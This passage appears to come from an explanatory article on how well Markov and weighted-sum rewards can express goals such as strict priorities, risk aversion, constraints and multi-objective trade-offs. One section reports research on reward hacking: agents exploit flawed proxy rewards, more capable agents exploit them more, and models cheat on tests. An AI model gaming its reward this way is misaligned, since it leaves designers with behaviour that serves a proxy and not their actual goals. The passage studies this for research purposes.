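But each delivery is still either entirely fast or entirely safe, so a pedestrian who meets the robot on a fast delivery gets no benefit from the average. A weighted sum also gives the robot no reason to flip the coin, because at w = 0.5 the coin and both extremes score 5, and at any other weight one of the extremes scores higher.

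A different reward can make the compromise the best choice. If the reward at the end of each delivery is the lower of the two scores, the compromise receives 4 and everything else, including the coin, receives 0. This reward is still a single number, but it is not a sum of terms, and the robot must track both scores during the delivery.

### Goals that depend on what has already happened

An ordinary reward function is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current situation and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied goals that combine several objectives, each with its own reward. They proved that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies as such a goal does, then some weighted sum of the objectives' rewards does too.

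Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out several natural goals:

- giving safety strict priority and comparing speed only when safety is equal
- making the worst of the scores as high as possible
- meeting as many minimum scores as possible
- maximising speed while keeping safety above a minimum

The theorem concerns the full ranking of policies. If a designer only needs one particular deterministic policy to be optimal, a suitable Markov reward always exists. One example is a reward given only for the actions that policy takes, but the designer would already have to know those actions. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the order of the others matters.

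Designers often approximate strict priority by giving the less important term a small weight. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes search agents whose reward is an answer score plus 0.25 times a score for finding useful documents, with both scores between 0 and 1. A fully correct answer therefore always outranks a fully wrong one. The priority can fail for partly correct answers, because an answer scoring 0.6 with perfect retrieval receives 0.85, more than an answer scoring 0.8 with none.

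Caution about risk causes a similar problem. Many people would take a guaranteed 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a function that rises more slowly at high values, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can produce such a transformation of the original return when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If a new reward ranks every conceivable sequence of events as the old one did, its return is the old return times a positive constant, plus another constant, which leaves the agent's attitude to risk unchanged.

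Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected. Adding the running total to the state lets the agent account for this, but also gives it many more states to learn about.

An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" is also difficult to express as a reward, because it concerns what the agent could do and a reward depends on what the agent does. In a single known environment, the designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the rest. But Skalse and Abate show that no single reward expresses such a goal in every environment.

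### Two rooms in different colours

Designers may instead start from a list of acceptable behaviours. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, it proves that there is an environment and a task in it that no Markov reward captures.

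The result assumes that the environment is finite, the discount factor is fixed, policies and rewards are deterministic, and policies are compared by their returns from the starting state. It does not cover how rewards affect learning. One example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If the state contains only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

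A smaller example, adapted from another of theirs, shows why. A robot paints two rooms, one after the other, and must paint them different colours. Its state tells it only which room it is in. Suppose it earns a for red and b for blue in the first room, and c for red and d for blue in the second:

- Acceptable: red then blue earns a + d, and blue then red earns b + c.
- Unacceptable: red twice earns a + c, and blue twice earns b + d.

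The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, whatever the four rewards are, the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. If the state also includes the first room's colour, the designer can solve this by rewarding a mismatch.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states, and in nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

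They tested the algorithm on Russell and Norvig's grid, with a higher chance of slipping, and asked for two very cautious policies. An agent trained on the resulting reward learned one of them exactly, while an agent trained on the usual +1 and −1 behaved slightly differently. The algorithm needs a complete model of the environment, and a reward that works in one environment may fail in another.

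### When one reward can stand in for another

Designers rarely have the true reward, so they train on a substitute, or proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if, for some pair of policies, switching from one policy to the other raises the return under one function and lowers it under the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. The table compares two proxies that leave rooms out:

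| What the robot cleans | True value | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic, half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The proxy that rewards cleaning two rooms never reverses the true reward's ranking as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. But if the robot may act at random, cleaning the attic half the time gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen, despite having a lower true reward.

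Skalse and colleagues proved that randomness always has this effect. Their result covers any finite environment and any set of policies that contains some policy along with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. If two Markov rewards are unhackable on such a set, then either one of them rates every policy in the set equally, or both rank the policies identically. The set of all policies and the set of all nearly optimal policies both meet the condition. Potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the original and shaped rewards are unhackable.

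For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, every reward function has an unhackable substitute that ranks the policies differently and doesn't rate them all equally. This requires only that at least two of the policies differ in how often they take some action in some state. The theorem guarantees that such a substitute exists, but not that a designer would write it.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is very strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only disagreement involves a policy that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to do so. Hackability means that optimising the proxy could do harm, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

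### More capable agents and flawed rewards

In an early experiment of this kind, Pan and colleagues (2022) paired deliberately flawed rewards with true ones in several environments. According to Skalse and colleagues, reward hacking occurred in five of nine settings. More capable agents tended to exploit the flaws more. In some cases, both rewards rose at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the flawed one kept rising.

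Later results suggest that capability doesn't fully explain how much an agent exploits a flawed reward. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments with language models, described earlier, quality also rose and then fell as training continued, but less abruptly. On Gray Swan's cheating tests, Google's Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Pan and colleagues kept each flawed reward fixed and changed the agent, whereas the Gemini models may have had different rewards as well as different abilities. A more capable agent may exploit a given flaw more but still cheat less overall because its developer has left fewer flaws in its reward.

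### Is a single number enough?

These limits matter for the argument in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) that the abilities we associate with intelligence can all arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. For instance, AlphaZero received a reward only for winning or losing at Go, yet it discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead.

Their claim is mainly about abilities, but they add that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences. They regard methods for handling several objectives as solutions to special cases that a general method would also solve.

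Vamplew and colleagues argue the reverse, that a single reward is the special case because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. Besides the gap in weighted sums, they object that an agent trained on a total can't adapt quickly when priorities change, because it never learned about the parts separately. They agree that a single reward is enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation.

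Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects and ends up inventing technology or building a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues also object that this kind of unrestricted pursuit is dangerous. Adding objectives would help only if the new ones covered what the pebble reward leaves out.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a reward. Silver and colleagues let the reward depend on everything that has happened so far, so it could be the lower of two totals, or the logarithm of one. Skalse and Abate's proofs don't rule that out, because they cover only Markov rewards, which don't depend on the past. Designers mostly write sums of Markov terms, which are much more restrictive than a reward that can depend on the whole history.

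*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express a goal. A goal here is a ranking of uncertain histories, and the discount factor may vary from step to step. Such a reward exists if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard ones for rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth requires that adding the same step before two possible futures only scales the preference between them. The painting task breaks this axiom, because painting the first room red reverses which colour is better for the second.

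A goal with a fixed limit can break one of the standard axioms, called independence. Suppose a delivery company wants the highest average speed, provided that average safety is at least 5:

| Plan | Speed | Safety | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| B | 10 | 2 | No |
| Half A, half C | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 5 | 6 | Yes |

Plan C scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety. The company prefers A to B, but it prefers an equal mixture of B and C to an equal mixture of A and C. No expected sum of rewards can reproduce that reversal, because mixing in C adds the same amount to both.

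Bowling and colleagues treat such goals as outside the hypothesis because the goals are not rational in the standard sense. But a company with an annual safety limit might reasonably rank its plans this way. We can't determine mathematically whether to give up the goal or the axiom.

The question remains open. Abel co-wrote *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, and two years later *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) listed the reward hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas. Lecture slides from McGill University, also called *Reward is Enough*, give "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possible improvement.

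### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A designer who knows the minimum acceptable safety can state it directly and let training find the weight. The usual method gives the agent a reward equivalent to:

speed + λ × (safety − minimum)

The weight λ is called a multiplier. Training raises it while safety is below the minimum and lowers it while safety is above, but λ never goes below zero. Su and Cardie's adaptive length penalty worked in much the same way, but with a minimum for accuracy instead of safety.

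A limit is often easier to choose than a weight. People can discuss how many kilometres a car should drive per crash, but few could say how many metres of progress a crash is worth.

The method doesn't fill the gap in weighted sums, however. With a minimum safety of 4, the delivery robot's three original policies score:

- Fast: 10 − 4λ
- Compromise: 4
- Safe: 6λ

The fast and safe policies tie at λ = 1, where both score 6, so the compromise never scores highest. If the robot always adopts the best policy for the current λ, it alternates between the two extremes. Over time it uses the fast policy for 60% of deliveries and the safe one for 40%, for an average of (6, 4). This meets the limit on average but breaks it on most deliveries. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets one of the extremes.

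### Keeping the rewards separate

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each objective. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to use these rewards. If the designer has a rule for trading off the objectives, which need not be a weighted sum, the agent can learn one policy for that rule. Otherwise, the agent can learn a set of policies for a person to choose from later. For the delivery robot, that set would include the compromise.

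Choosing later also makes the choice easier to change. One agent that Vamplew and colleagues describe watches a person's reaction after each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its estimate of their preferences and switches to another policy it has already learned.

The main drawback is the number of policies to learn. According to Vamplew and colleagues, most of these algorithms are efficient only with a few objectives, and most research uses two to four. For very large models, learning even a small set of policies may be impractical. One alternative is to fine-tune a copy of the model for each objective, then average the copies' network weights in the proportions the user wants.

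Some language-model systems learn separate rewards and add them up for training. One has separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, and trains on weighted combinations of their scores. The designer can see and adjust each part, but the combined reward still has the limits of a weighted sum.

### Steering a policy after training

A designer can also leave the trained policy alone and change how the agent uses it. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) compared this with adding a bonus during training. Their agents defended a simulated computer network by removing malware, setting up decoys and restoring compromised machines.

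The ordinary reward penalised successful attacks but left out the database, front-end and login servers. These servers mattered for the other goals of confidentiality (keeping data private), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping services running). An agent trained on this reward did nothing to protect those servers.

One remedy was to train a new agent with a bonus for each action that served the chosen goal. The other mixed the original policy with a protective one that favoured such actions:

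π(a) = (1 − α) × π_task(a) + α × π_protect(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of taking action a, and α sets the strength of the steering. An adaptive version set α to 1 whenever it detected an attack on an important server and to 0 otherwise.

Availability depends on all three kinds of server, and the results for it show how differently the methods performed on larger networks. Each cell gives the damage to the three goals (lower is better), then the ordinary task reward (closer to zero is better). The bonus had a weight of 3.

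| Machines | Ordinary training | Training bonus | Adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.61 / −588 | 0.01 / −1,146 | 0.08 / −1,842 |
| 31 | 0.60 / −1,054 | 0.02 / −2,513 | 0.08 / −5,353 |
| 46 | 0.59 / −2,102 | 0.48 / −2,974 | 0.08 / −11,206 |
| 61 | 0.61 / −2,358 | 0.61 / −2,938 | 0.08 / −17,074 |

On the two smaller networks, the training bonus was better on both measures. On the largest, the bonus gave no protection, while steering worked as well as before. But the steered agent's task reward there was −17,074, far worse than the −9,248 of a defender that only watched the network.

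Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare or too diluted as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673. If so, the agent failed to learn how to protect the servers, even though doing so would still have earned a reward.

The paper emphasises another measure, the share of steps on which the agent chose a protective action. This measure favours steering, because steering sets that share almost directly. For confidentiality on the largest network, the share was 52% with adaptive steering and 6% with the bonus. Yet the damage was nearly the same, at 0.32 with steering and 0.35 with the bonus, and the agent trained with the bonus had a slightly better task reward. The bonus clearly failed for availability, but its failure for confidentiality is much less clear.

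On the smallest network, moderate steering, which mixes the original policy with the fully protective one action by action, was a good compromise, like the delivery policy that scored (6, 6). With confidentiality as the goal, setting α to 0.5 gave a task reward of −991 and protective actions on 53% of steps. Choosing one of the two policies at random before each episode would have given an average task reward of about −2,118, with protective actions on half the steps.

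Steering also lets an operator change priorities without the retraining that each new bonus requires. But someone has to supply a score for how well every possible action serves each goal. The adaptive version also reacts late, protecting a server only after an attack on it has succeeded.
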